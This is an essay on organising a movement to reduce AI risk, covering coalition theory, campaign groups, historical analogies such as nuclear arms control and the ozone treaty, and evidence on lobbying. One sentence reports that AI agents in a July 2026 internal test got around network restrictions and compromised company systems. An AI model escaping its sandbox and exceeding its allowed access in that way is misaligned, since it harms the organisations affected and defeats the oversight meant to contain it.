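# Building a social movement to reduce AI risk: education, governance, law and the historical comparisons

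## What a technology-risk movement is, and who makes up the AI one

A technology-risk movement is a social movement whose members believe that some technology endangers the public and want governments or companies to restrict it, redesign it or give it up. Campaigns against nuclear weapons, industrial pollutants and risky experiments in biology are the best-known cases. Specialists usually understood the danger before most of the public had heard of it, and campaigners had to turn a technical worry into a political one. Since 2023, people who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have been trying to do the same. Most of them worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and many want a pause, meaning a temporary halt to developing those systems. Their movement is still small, and its members disagree about what the danger is.

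### Movements, strategies and salience

A social movement is a sustained effort by many people and groups, partly outside formal politics, to change policy or norms (shared expectations about proper conduct). In the British campaign against the slave trade, for example, former slaves, lawyers, religious leaders and members of parliament pressed lawmakers while popular support grew.

Campaigners who follow an inside strategy seek change through briefings, expert advice and jobs in government or companies. For example, safety researchers at an AI company might persuade its managers to set aside computing power for their work. Campaigners who follow an outside strategy use public pressure, including petitions, protests, boycotts and votes. In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a thirty-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco (Morgan 2026, in UnHerd).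 According to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, people worried about AI worked mostly on the inside until around 2023.

Salience is the weight people give an issue when they vote or act, as distinct from their opinion about it. If a voter tells a pollster that AI might end humanity but then chooses a candidate for promises on fuel prices, the voter has a strong opinion about AI risk, but the issue has low salience for them.

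### Advocacy coalitions

An advocacy coalition is a set of officials, scientists, campaigners, journalists and others who share core beliefs about a policy and coordinate over years. In Japan's long dispute over wildlife, for example, the Liberal Democratic Party, the environment ministry and the national hunting association promoted hunting, while left-wing parties and environmental groups opposed it.

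The political scientist Paul Sabatier introduced the idea in the 1980s and developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith into the advocacy coalition framework, a general account of how policy changes. In *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, Sabatier and Weible describe it as a tool for "wicked" problems, in which goals conflict, experts dispute the technical facts and several levels of government are involved. AI policy fits that description well.

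Sabatier's account starts with people's beliefs. *Understanding the Dynamics of More Restrictive Medicines Policy*, a study of Australia's decision to tighten access to codeine, describes three layers of belief. Deep core beliefs are about the world and society in general. Policy core beliefs are about how important a problem in one policy area is, what causes it and what would solve it. Secondary beliefs are narrower, such as a view on which agency should run a licensing scheme. People who share policy core beliefs form coalitions, which compete with each other using research, the media, public opinion and their contacts among decision-makers. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) treat the resulting policy as a translation of the winning coalition's beliefs.

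Policy then changes through slow learning or through shocks. People learn from evidence, but they mostly adjust their secondary beliefs and leave the policy core alone. *Policy analysis in sport*, in its review of such theories, lists Sabatier's premise that policy change can take ten years or more. Faster change requires a shock. *Exploring mechanisms that explain how coalition groups are formed*, on maternal and child health in Nigeria, follows the framework in treating an external shock as necessary for major change. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, on two centuries of Swiss flood policy, adds shocks from inside politics, such as the fall of a governing coalition.

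*Applying the advocacy coalition framework to wildlife management*, the source of the Japanese example, tested twelve of the framework's hypotheses, including one that allies and opponents stay on the same sides for a decade or so. It reported full or partial support for nine of the twelve. That is encouraging for the theory, but counting partial support is lenient, and wildlife policy in one country is weak evidence for a forecast about AI.

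Many AI campaigners expect dangerous systems within a few years, which is less time than Sabatier allowed for a policy to change. If he was roughly right, they could not count on converting their opponents and would have to rely on people who have not yet taken a side, a change of government, or an accident. A shock such as an accident may be necessary but not enough. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal test at OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that President Trump was still resisting calls for more oversight two months later.

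In *The Age of AI Anxiety*, Tran (2025) follows the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain in dividing the AI debate into three camps. Accelerationists see AI as a competitive necessity and want little oversight. "Safetyists" fear catastrophe and want licences, audits before release and an international regime. Sceptics regard AI as a normal technology and want attention on its present harms, such as bias, fraud and corporate concentration. Tran blames the quarrel between safetyists and sceptics for stalling regulation, but she also credits an unlikely alliance with helping to defeat a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. This suggests that people who disagree about the problem can block a measure together, though agreeing on an alternative is harder.

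### What campaigners are afraid of

Campaigners cite at least six dangers. One is misuse, where people use AI to cause harm, from cyberattacks to the spread of disease. Another is loss of control, where a system more capable than its makers pursues goals they did not intend and they cannot stop it. A third is concentrated power, where a handful of companies and their owners gain a hold over the economy and government. The other three are lost jobs, harm to children, and the electricity and water that data centres use.

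These worries draw different people, as a march in London on 28 February 2026 showed. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that the leaders of PauseAI, one of the organisers, spoke of threats to human existence. A lecturer who had won a class action against Apple spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came because AI companies were copying their work, and one had spent six hours sewing a flag with the message that AI is a thief. Many marchers brought up water and data centres. One marcher, who had studied computational intelligence, doubted that current models were anywhere near catastrophic but feared where the technology was heading.

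Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, told that crowd that they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down. In Sabatier's terms, the marchers shared only part of a policy core, because they agreed on the remedy but not on the cause or importance of the problem. One safety-minded marcher thought the event had mostly been about billionaires, despite its stated purpose, and expected to regret attending if journalists covered it that way (*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*). The writer Robin Sloan joined a San Francisco march in July because its demand was specific, and wrote that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general (*Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan 2026).

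### From an open letter to the Senate floor

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. More than a thousand technology leaders and experts signed it, including Elon Musk. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to warn about the technology. Within weeks the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The companies did not stop training, and PauseAI formed the same year to campaign for a halt.

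For two years little of this led to street protests. In June 2025 a writer from Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, argued in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that no movement yet existed. She named five things a movement needs: grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a story to tell, resources and political openings. She thought people were still more taken with their chatbots than afraid of them. That October the Future of Life Institute issued a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. The first letter had asked companies for a six-month pause, but the new statement set no fixed end date. Its signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far outdoes humans at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

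Larger marches followed in 2026. PauseAI (2026) described the February event in London, which drew about 300 people, as the largest protest ever to focus on AI; Transformer's reporter said only that it was the largest in Britain. A second group, Stop the AI Race, marched in San Francisco in March, July and September. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado* reported that on 14 November the group held rallies in about twenty cities, from Paris to Montreal, to ask Trump and Xi Jinping for a treaty against superintelligence.

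On 2 December Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and he planned to reintroduce a bill in January that would do both, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He spoke of jobs, privacy, children, democracy and cyberattacks before turning to extinction, covering nearly every worry raised in London. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades. Sanders also acknowledged that his critics might be right and the technology might prove safe.

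By then, the situation had changed relative to the five ingredients of June 2025. The July incident was a plausible trigger, and a well-known politician was making the case. Campaigners still had little money, while their opponents had plenty.

### The groups

Parliamentary lobbyists work almost entirely within the political system. ControlAI, a London non-profit, meets British parliamentarians and asks them to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

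Mass-membership groups recruit the public and stay within the law. PauseAI says it is active in more than fourteen countries, and its volunteers lobby as well as march. *One year of PauseAI UK* mentions several volunteers who have met their members of the European Parliament. A former film-industry story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set up Pull the Plug in Britain in late 2025. The group wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops.

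Direct-action groups break the law openly and without violence. Two activists who met through PauseAI, which forbids such tactics, started Stop AI in San Francisco in 2024. Stop AI members have blocked office building entrances and chained the doors shut.

Company employees have leverage that outsiders lack, because the companies need their work. Google staff walked out over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI in drone warfare, and Google withdrew from it. In September 2026 a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and an engineer at Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Sanders's bill.

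Unions and faith groups took up AI because of commitments they already had. The Writers Guild of America and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA struck in 2023, partly to win protection against machine-written scripts and digital copies of performers. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI the same year.

Local opponents of data centres object to particular buildings, usually over power, water or land, and many have no view on superintelligence. They have won more votes than any other group in this list. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict data-centre development, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026).

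The industry has its own political organisations. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI development and oppose those who do not.

### The chain from awareness to lower risk

To make a technology safer, a campaign must complete several steps, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. People must become aware of the danger, and it must be prominent enough in their minds to affect how they act. Some of them must then form an organised constituency that politicians can identify and expect to hear from again. Officials must adopt a rule, someone must enforce it, and the rule must lower the risk.

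Awareness is the easiest to measure and to overrate. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were answering a pollster's question, and the figure doesn't measure how many would change their vote over the risk.

The data-centre votes are much better evidence of salience, since people acted by voting. Sanders presented them to the Senate as an "unmistakable message" to Congress. But a resident who votes to keep a server hall out of her county has not asked for a ban on superintelligence, and she may be content if the developer builds in the next state. These voters form a constituency whose demand only partly overlaps with Sanders's.

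Even a famous appeal may not lead to an official decision. Tran writes that after the 2023 letter, governments held summits and issued statements and frameworks but adopted few enforceable measures, and the companies kept releasing larger models. Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress when he introduced it.

Governments can also act without mass public support, but their decisions may then not last. Insiders helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 and the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of the Act. A popular movement might have helped protect the Act, but a new president can cancel a predecessor's order even if a large movement supports it.

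A restriction can be enforced without lowering risk if the activity moves elsewhere. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven got what they asked of their employer, but the Pentagon continued with other contractors. A pause that bound only one AI company could fail in the same way, so in July Stop the AI Race asked each company's chief executive to commit to a pause if every other major laboratory did the same.

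The chain can also mislead in the other direction, when a campaign gets what it wanted for other reasons. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reported that, shortly before Sanders spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next frontier model while it strengthened its safety measures. Protesters outside Anthropic's offices had been asking for something similar since March. But the delay also followed months of security incidents and warnings from inside the industry, so the order of events alone doesn't show how much the protesters contributed to it, if at all.

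## Choosing a historical comparison and testing what carries over

Campaigns to restrain AI are too young to judge by their results, so both sides argue from older technologies. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed that a single international body do the most advanced AI research and that such work be banned elsewhere. As a precedent, it cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In his book *The Coming Wave*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman drew the opposite lesson from technologies used across the whole economy, such as the printing press. He concluded that societies that tried to keep them out always gave in eventually.

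Both are analogical arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes these as arguments that use accepted similarities between two things to support the claim that they are alike in some further way. The conclusion is never certain, and some similarities support it much better than others.

### A test in four steps

Anyone who cites a precedent should name the causal step it supports. A precedent that supports one step between public awareness and lower risk may offer no support for the next. The discovery of the ozone hole may help to show that striking evidence can prompt governments to act, but it can't show that inspectors would find a hidden data centre. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, uses the tobacco and oil industries to show that companies can misrepresent important data while lawmakers are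 deciding what to do, but disclaims any suggestion that AI companies have the same motives.

The next step is to list the conditions that made the precedent work, which matter more than surface resemblance. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations among different things, whether or not they look alike. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) lists guidelines from the philosopher Paul Bartha, who gives more weight to analogies that involve causes and to conclusions that several analogies support. If states could limit bombs because they could track the material that goes into them, and AI developers also depend on something states can track, the comparison has a solid basis even though a bomb and a chatbot look nothing alike.

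The next step is to check each condition against AI and write down the differences as well as the similarities. The historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May designed a procedure of this kind for government staff in the 1980s. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes how officials list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming, and then how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs. May thought that anyone who could not name at least three similarities and three differences needed to discuss the matter further. Donato suggests that such a list might have warned American planners in 2009 that tactics used successfully in Iraq might not work as well in Afghanistan.

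The last step, a search for failed cases of the same kind, is the easiest to skip. Without it, the argument suffers from selection bias, a distortion that arises when researchers choose cases by their outcome. Suppose eight out of ten successful campaigns followed a focusing event, a sudden, visible accident or disclosure that draws attention to a risk. If 32 out of 40 failed campaigns also followed one, the rate is 80 per cent in both groups. These figures give no reason to think that focusing events helped, but a study of the successful campaigns alone would miss this.

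Choosing cases by their outcome has misled good scholars. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and reached different conclusions from the original each time. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare rules for picking cases and found that some were far more reliable than others. But Gisselquist writes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development Considerations for Case Selection* that scholars commonly admit to choosing cases for practical reasons and working out the comparison afterwards.

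Failed attempts at arms control are easy to find. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) mentions the rules on submarines, air-delivered weapons and poison gas from around the start of the twentieth century. Governments sincerely wanted mutual restraint but could not achieve it in wartime, so agreeing that a weapon is terrible is not enough to ensure restraint.

### Eight conditions to check

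Visible victims make a danger easier to believe in, and a cheap substitute lets companies obey a rule without losing their business. Both affect how many people want a restriction and how hard others fight it.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), most frontier AI development takes place in the United States, so the US government could halt much of it on its own for a short time. A longer halt would need other countries to join, and they would want a way to verify that everyone is keeping the agreement.

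Nuclear treaties give some reason to hope that AI treaties could be verified. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked at three types of treaty and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each, although weaker predecessors had failed badly. He is cautiously optimistic about verification for AI projects that need enormous computing power. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments would have to put every large cluster of AI chips in a monitored data centre, track the production of new chips and restrict some research. Military software is harder to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares it with biological weapons, where verification has long been a problem, and argues that AI will be worse because inspectors would struggle to tell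 civilian systems from military ones.

Military value makes governments reluctant to stop while a rival might continue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium, a temporary halt that may be voluntary or legally binding, can sometimes serve a state's own interests. This depends partly on how much the winner of a race would gain, but the paper finds little room for a moratorium at present.

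The speed of technical change determines how long a rule stays useful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a system of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 27,000 chips today would need 1,000 in three years, and a limit meant to cover it would have to fall by the same factor. The proposed agreement would therefore restrict both chips and research on better methods. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that the supply of computing power keeps growing during a pause. A country that cheated late in the pause would need less time to match the most advanced systems from before the pause than one that cheated early, leaving its rivals less time to respond.

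Commercial opponents can fund lobbying and election campaigns, as the AI industry does through Leading the Future's super PACs. Divided insiders, meaning researchers, employees or companies that break with their own field and support a restriction, help a movement because the public and officials tend to trust them. AI has many such insiders, but Abdalla's *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* finds that protests by technology workers succeed less often than they used to, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that they cannot cancel under pressure from staff.

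The table applies these conditions to three older technologies, during the debates over restricting them, and to frontier AI in late 2026. Recombinant DNA is genetic material that biologists make by joining pieces from different sources.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Skin cancer; later an ozone hole | None | None yet from the feared catastrophe |
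| Cheap substitute | None with equal deterrent power | Yes, by the late 1980s | Not needed; safer labs sufficed | Narrow AI, for some uses only |
| Number of developers | A few states | A few large chemical firms | Many university labs | A handful of leading companies |
| Ease of verification | Poor at first, later good | Fairly easy: factory output | Hard: ordinary lab benches | Chips feasible, software hard |
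| Military value | Very high | Low | Uncertain | High |
| Commercial opponents | Weak; states ran the work | Strong, then divided | Weak at first | Very strong |
| Speed of change | Seven years from fission to bomb | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
| Divided insiders | Yes, many physicists | Yes, eventually DuPont | Yes, leading biologists | Yes, staff and some executives |

No older technology matches AI in every row. Nuclear weapons are closest to AI in military value, and recombinant DNA is closest in its lack of victims. The ozone chemicals are fairly close in the number of developers, but they differ from AI on most of the conditions that made them easy to give up.

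This is a problem for MAGIC's precedent, the Montreal Protocol, in which a warning from scientists led governments to agree to a binding worldwide limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the treaty's success to clear scientific agreement, alternative technologies and financial help for poorer countries. Governments could copy the financial help. But AI experts still disagree about the danger, and a company that sells the most capable system has no safer product of equal value to replace it. The chemical maker DuPont, by contrast, came to see that regulation would create a market for its substitutes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) dates the original scientific warning to 1974 and the treaty's entry into force to 1989. Few AI campaigners think they have fifteen years.

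Looking at failed cases weakens the argument for MAGIC further. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations soon after the Second World War, would have given an international organisation a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. It was much closer to MAGIC's design than the ozone treaty is, and it failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one explanation, that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The ozone case still supports a smaller claim, that an industry may stop resisting a rule once it can profit from complying.

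### What researchers have learned from nuclear history

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language papers and reports, then followed up their references. She sorted the works into four problem areas.

One group of works covers the early atomic age, and some of these examine whether secrecy could have prevented the bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into even the Manhattan Project, and he concludes that researchers shouldn't postpone AI safety work in the hope that a leading laboratory can keep its secrets and take its time at the end.

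Works on international security borrow ideas about deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back because each could sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects.

Scholars of treaties and institutions have written a lot about whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Most stress how badly the model fits. Those who study domestic safety regulation look instead to nuclear power stations. Some propose requiring AI developers to prove that certain risks are below a set limit, as nuclear operators do. Hatz finds this group fairly optimistic, which makes sense because a national safety regulator doesn't need a rival power's consent.

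Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI, unlike a bomb, has uses throughout the economy. They add that software is hard to detect, private companies lead the work, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology is changing quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can be useful even when it fits badly. Nuclear strategy provides concepts for describing a rivalry, and its failures serve as warnings. Its boldest proposals also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. Niels Bohr, for example, argued for international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt in person.

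Philosophers make similar distinctions. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, separates predictive analogies from conceptual ones, and *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) argues for a "generative" use that goes beyond prediction. Hatz is right that these uses don't require a close match, but they also provide no evidence that a policy would work. Bohr got his meetings but not international control. These uses can also make the analogy impossible to criticise, if a good match counts as a lesson and a bad match as a warning.

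Her sample may also make the analogy look more useful than it is. She left out works that discussed it without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations, which probably excluded some people who think the comparison is useless. She does report a deeper problem that several of the 43 raise, which is that the atomic age happened only once, so nobody can test what would have happened otherwise.

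### How much did protests matter?

In *Efficacy of AI Activism: Have We Ever Said No?*, Charlie Harrison (2023) argues against Suleyman that the spread of electricity or printing is a poor guide to whether people can restrain AI. Lone inventors developed many of those technologies, while large companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. Harrison preferred cases with commercial and military pressures similar to those on AI, and wrote six case studies after two to five hours of research on each.

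He then estimated how much difference protest and public advocacy made in each case, compared with what would have happened without them. His range is 20 to 40 per cent for President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze in the 1980s, 30 to 50 per cent for Europe's halt on approving genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s, and 40 to 70 per cent for changes in British climate policy in 2019. His figures are much lower for Sweden's decision to abandon nuclear weapons (1 to 15 per cent) and for tighter international rules on ozone chemicals from 1990 (1 to 10 per cent).

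Each figure is the probability of the outcome with protests minus its probability without them. If Europe would have had a 30 per cent chance of halting GM crops without protests and a 70 per cent chance with them, the protests' influence was 40 percentage points. That doesn't mean protesters did 40 per cent of the work. Harrison originally subtracted the probability without protests from 100 per cent. He changed the definition after Jobst Heitzig pointed out in a comment that it overstated the protests' influence, because an event that happened was not necessarily certain to happen.

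He calls the ranges confidence intervals, but they are his own judgement after a few hours of reading rather than calculations from data. He acknowledges this and discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. The GM estimate is probably the most reliable, because he examined that case at greater length in *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*.

Harrison's selection of cases is a bigger weakness than the short research time. He looked for cases in which protest might have influenced the restraint of a technology, so his sample can show that protests sometimes matter but not how often. A commenter suggested a bias in the other direction, because once protesters have stopped a technology, people may decide that it was never viable and fail to count it as a victory. That may be true, but nobody has counted the failures either, so we can't tell which bias is larger.

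Mikhail Samin, who also wants to prevent dangerous AI, objected that none of these campaigns had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. He argued that governments had not seen any of the technologies as so important to national competitiveness, and he thought AI was more like the railways. Harrison answered that companies' actual spending matters more than what they could afford. He also noted that the German government closed its nuclear power stations even though a 2010 agreement to extend their working lives had offered energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits. The German case shows that an industry can lose even when it has a great deal of money at stake. But the AI industry's election spending since 2025 makes Samin's worry more serious than it was when the two men argued.

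Michael Dello noted that people had used nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and GM crops before restricting them, and that with a sufficiently dangerous AI system, waiting until after it was used might be too late. Harrison agreed, and suggested that GM crops might be the best comparison because they involved strong profit incentives and no disaster had occurred.

### Restraint by experts alone

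Aidinoff and Kaiser argue in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that scientists' attempts to police their own field have never been enough to earn public trust. That lesson may hold across several unlike cases. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some journals eventually held papers back, but Soviet physicists noticed the gap and took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible. In the 1970s biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments and drew up safety rules at the Asilomar conference, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, insisted on stricter ones after months of public meetings.

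Their third case, the polygraph or "lie detector", is about what happens when outsiders don't step in. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, first used his version on a real crime in 1921. Judges soon refused to accept the results as evidence, and scientists repeatedly helped keep them out of court. Little stopped the polygraph from spreading outside the courts. By 1983 American employers were giving more than a million tests a year to screen workers, according to a congressional research office, which found little evidence that the tests worked. Aidinoff and Kaiser see facial recognition going the same way. They conclude that oversight must include people outside the research community and that reviews must continue as the technology and its uses change.

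The agreement among three such different cases counts as some support by Bartha's standard. Aidinoff and Kaiser's suggestion that public rules helped Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology is less convincing, because the city also had Harvard and MIT. Three cases chosen to illustrate a point also can't establish that self-policing never works.

A fair test would need cases in which experts restrained a technology without outside pressure. The nearest candidate in Harrison's collection is SPICE, a British project to test equipment for cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere. Its own scientists cancelled it in 2012, and the lead scientist cited a conflict of interest over a patent. But they had already postponed the test, partly because they expected environmental groups to object. The project was also small and had no product to sell, so they had far less to lose by stopping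 than a frontier AI company would.

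## Choosing the kind of campaign and its demand

A new campaign has to decide who will press the government and what they will ask for. Experts can lobby officials directly, using knowledge the officials lack. A narrow group can take up a single issue for people with a particular stake in it, such as teenagers or illustrators. A mass movement tries to recruit enough supporters that politicians worry about losing their votes. The choice limits how detailed the demand can be, since a march needs one short enough to fit on a placard, while experts can give a senator's staff a forty-page proposal.

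### The atomic scientists

American physicists tried expert lobbying in 1945 and 1946, with mixed results. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote to the secretary of war about the bomb they were helping to build. The Franck Report predicted that other countries would have their own bombs within a few years, whatever secrets the United States kept, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the trust needed for international control. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island. Four senior scientists advising the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, considered a demonstration but could think of none likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than two months after the report.

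The group was right about the arms race. But secrecy rules prevented its members from taking their case to the public, and officials could ignore them without political consequences.

After the war the scientists could speak more freely. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, drafted by the War Department. It would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission, let serving military officers hold the top posts and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer and other senior figures endorsed it, but younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos opposed it and were angry that the House committee had planned only one day of hearings. They went to Washington, briefed members of Congress and reporters, and in November formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. They also worked with about sixty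 national organisations, including unions and churches, that wanted to teach their members about the bomb.

The May-Johnson bill stalled, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that gave control to civilians. When another senator proposed letting a military board review the civilians' decisions, thousands of people wrote to object, and the committee weakened the proposal. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, and five civilian commissioners took over the programme from the army the following January. The scientists probably deserve much of the credit, but officials in Truman's budget office also disliked the May-Johnson bill, because it gave the president too little control over the commission.

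Civilian control changed less than many of the scientists had hoped. The Act kept strict secrecy, with the death penalty for the worst offences, and the American stockpile grew from 9 bombs in 1946 to about 300 in 1950.

The scientists' larger aim was international control. In March 1946 a government committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which owed much to Oppenheimer. The report proposed putting uranium mines and every dangerous plant under an international authority. Inspectors would then not have to guess whether a country's plant was peaceful, because any such plant in national hands would break the rules. The Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, built on the report and added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the talks stalled. Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August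 1949.

The scientists won when they asked Congress to reject a particular bill and put civilians in charge, a definite demand that Congress could meet alone. They had no influence over Stalin, and an American mass movement would have had none either, so their failure abroad is a weak argument for building one. Their success at home can't be credited to expert lobbying alone, because they had the support of unions, churches and many letter writers, and they didn't have to persuade anyone that the bomb was real.

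### The dispute over a mass movement

AI campaigners disagree about how much experts can achieve without public support. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht urged funders and policy groups to stay away from movement-building. One reason he gives is that useful policy changes too quickly for a movement to keep up. The right rule depends, for example, on how good Chinese models are and how much computing power companies use to run models rather than train them. He thinks a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025. A small group of specialists can drop a demand when the facts change, but people who joined a movement because of that demand may feel betrayed.

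Leicht's example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people with very different motives behind one policy, but the UK Independence Party could not rally them behind other causes after the referendum. He notes that road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so the leaders of an AI movement would struggle to justify a change of course.

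He also expects other causes to take over the movement. Arguments about loss of control have not drawn crowds, so organisers would have to appeal to people worried about jobs, the environment or corporate power, who might then set the agenda.

Leicht's last main worry is that organised support would look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill, and he argues they did so because they believed the opposition to the ban was spontaneous. Politicians care less about the 5,000 people who contact them than about the much larger number who may feel the same way. If AI safety funders had recruited the 5,000, opponents could have dismissed all the concern, including what existed without recruitment. He would rather see a variety of narrow groups, each speaking for people with their own reasons to care about AI.

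PauseAI's leaders made the opposite case in 2026. They describe a legislator who hears an excellent briefing, believes it and does nothing, because her voters never mention the subject and the industry often does. As a real example, they say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them in Brussels that February but asked for more public support. They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who thought politicians judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. By that standard, even a clumsy letter from a voter counts. They also argue that a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list. They chose a pause under a binding treaty. They require national chapters to sign a common charter to limit capture.

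Neither side thinks a crowd can follow a complicated policy agenda, but they disagree about whether any single demand can stay useful for long enough. PauseAI's leaders call the pause an instrument and say they would back a better one if it appeared. But the pause will become harder to replace as they recruit more people to support it.

### What briefings won in Britain

The best evidence on expert lobbying about AI comes from ControlAI, a London non-profit that briefs parliamentarians. Its staff began with no contacts in December 2024. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she had briefed more than 70 lawmakers by mid-May 2025, divided fairly evenly between MPs, members of the House of Lords and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. After each briefing, ControlAI asks the lawmaker to sign its *Campaign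 Statement*, which says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026. About three full-time staff had done the parliamentary work, holding more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting, 48.5 per cent signed.

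The legislator PauseAI imagines, who is persuaded but does nothing, is not typical when the request is small. Nearly half of the people ControlAI briefed agreed to sign a statement about extinction, with little pressure from voters. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians and others, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatures.

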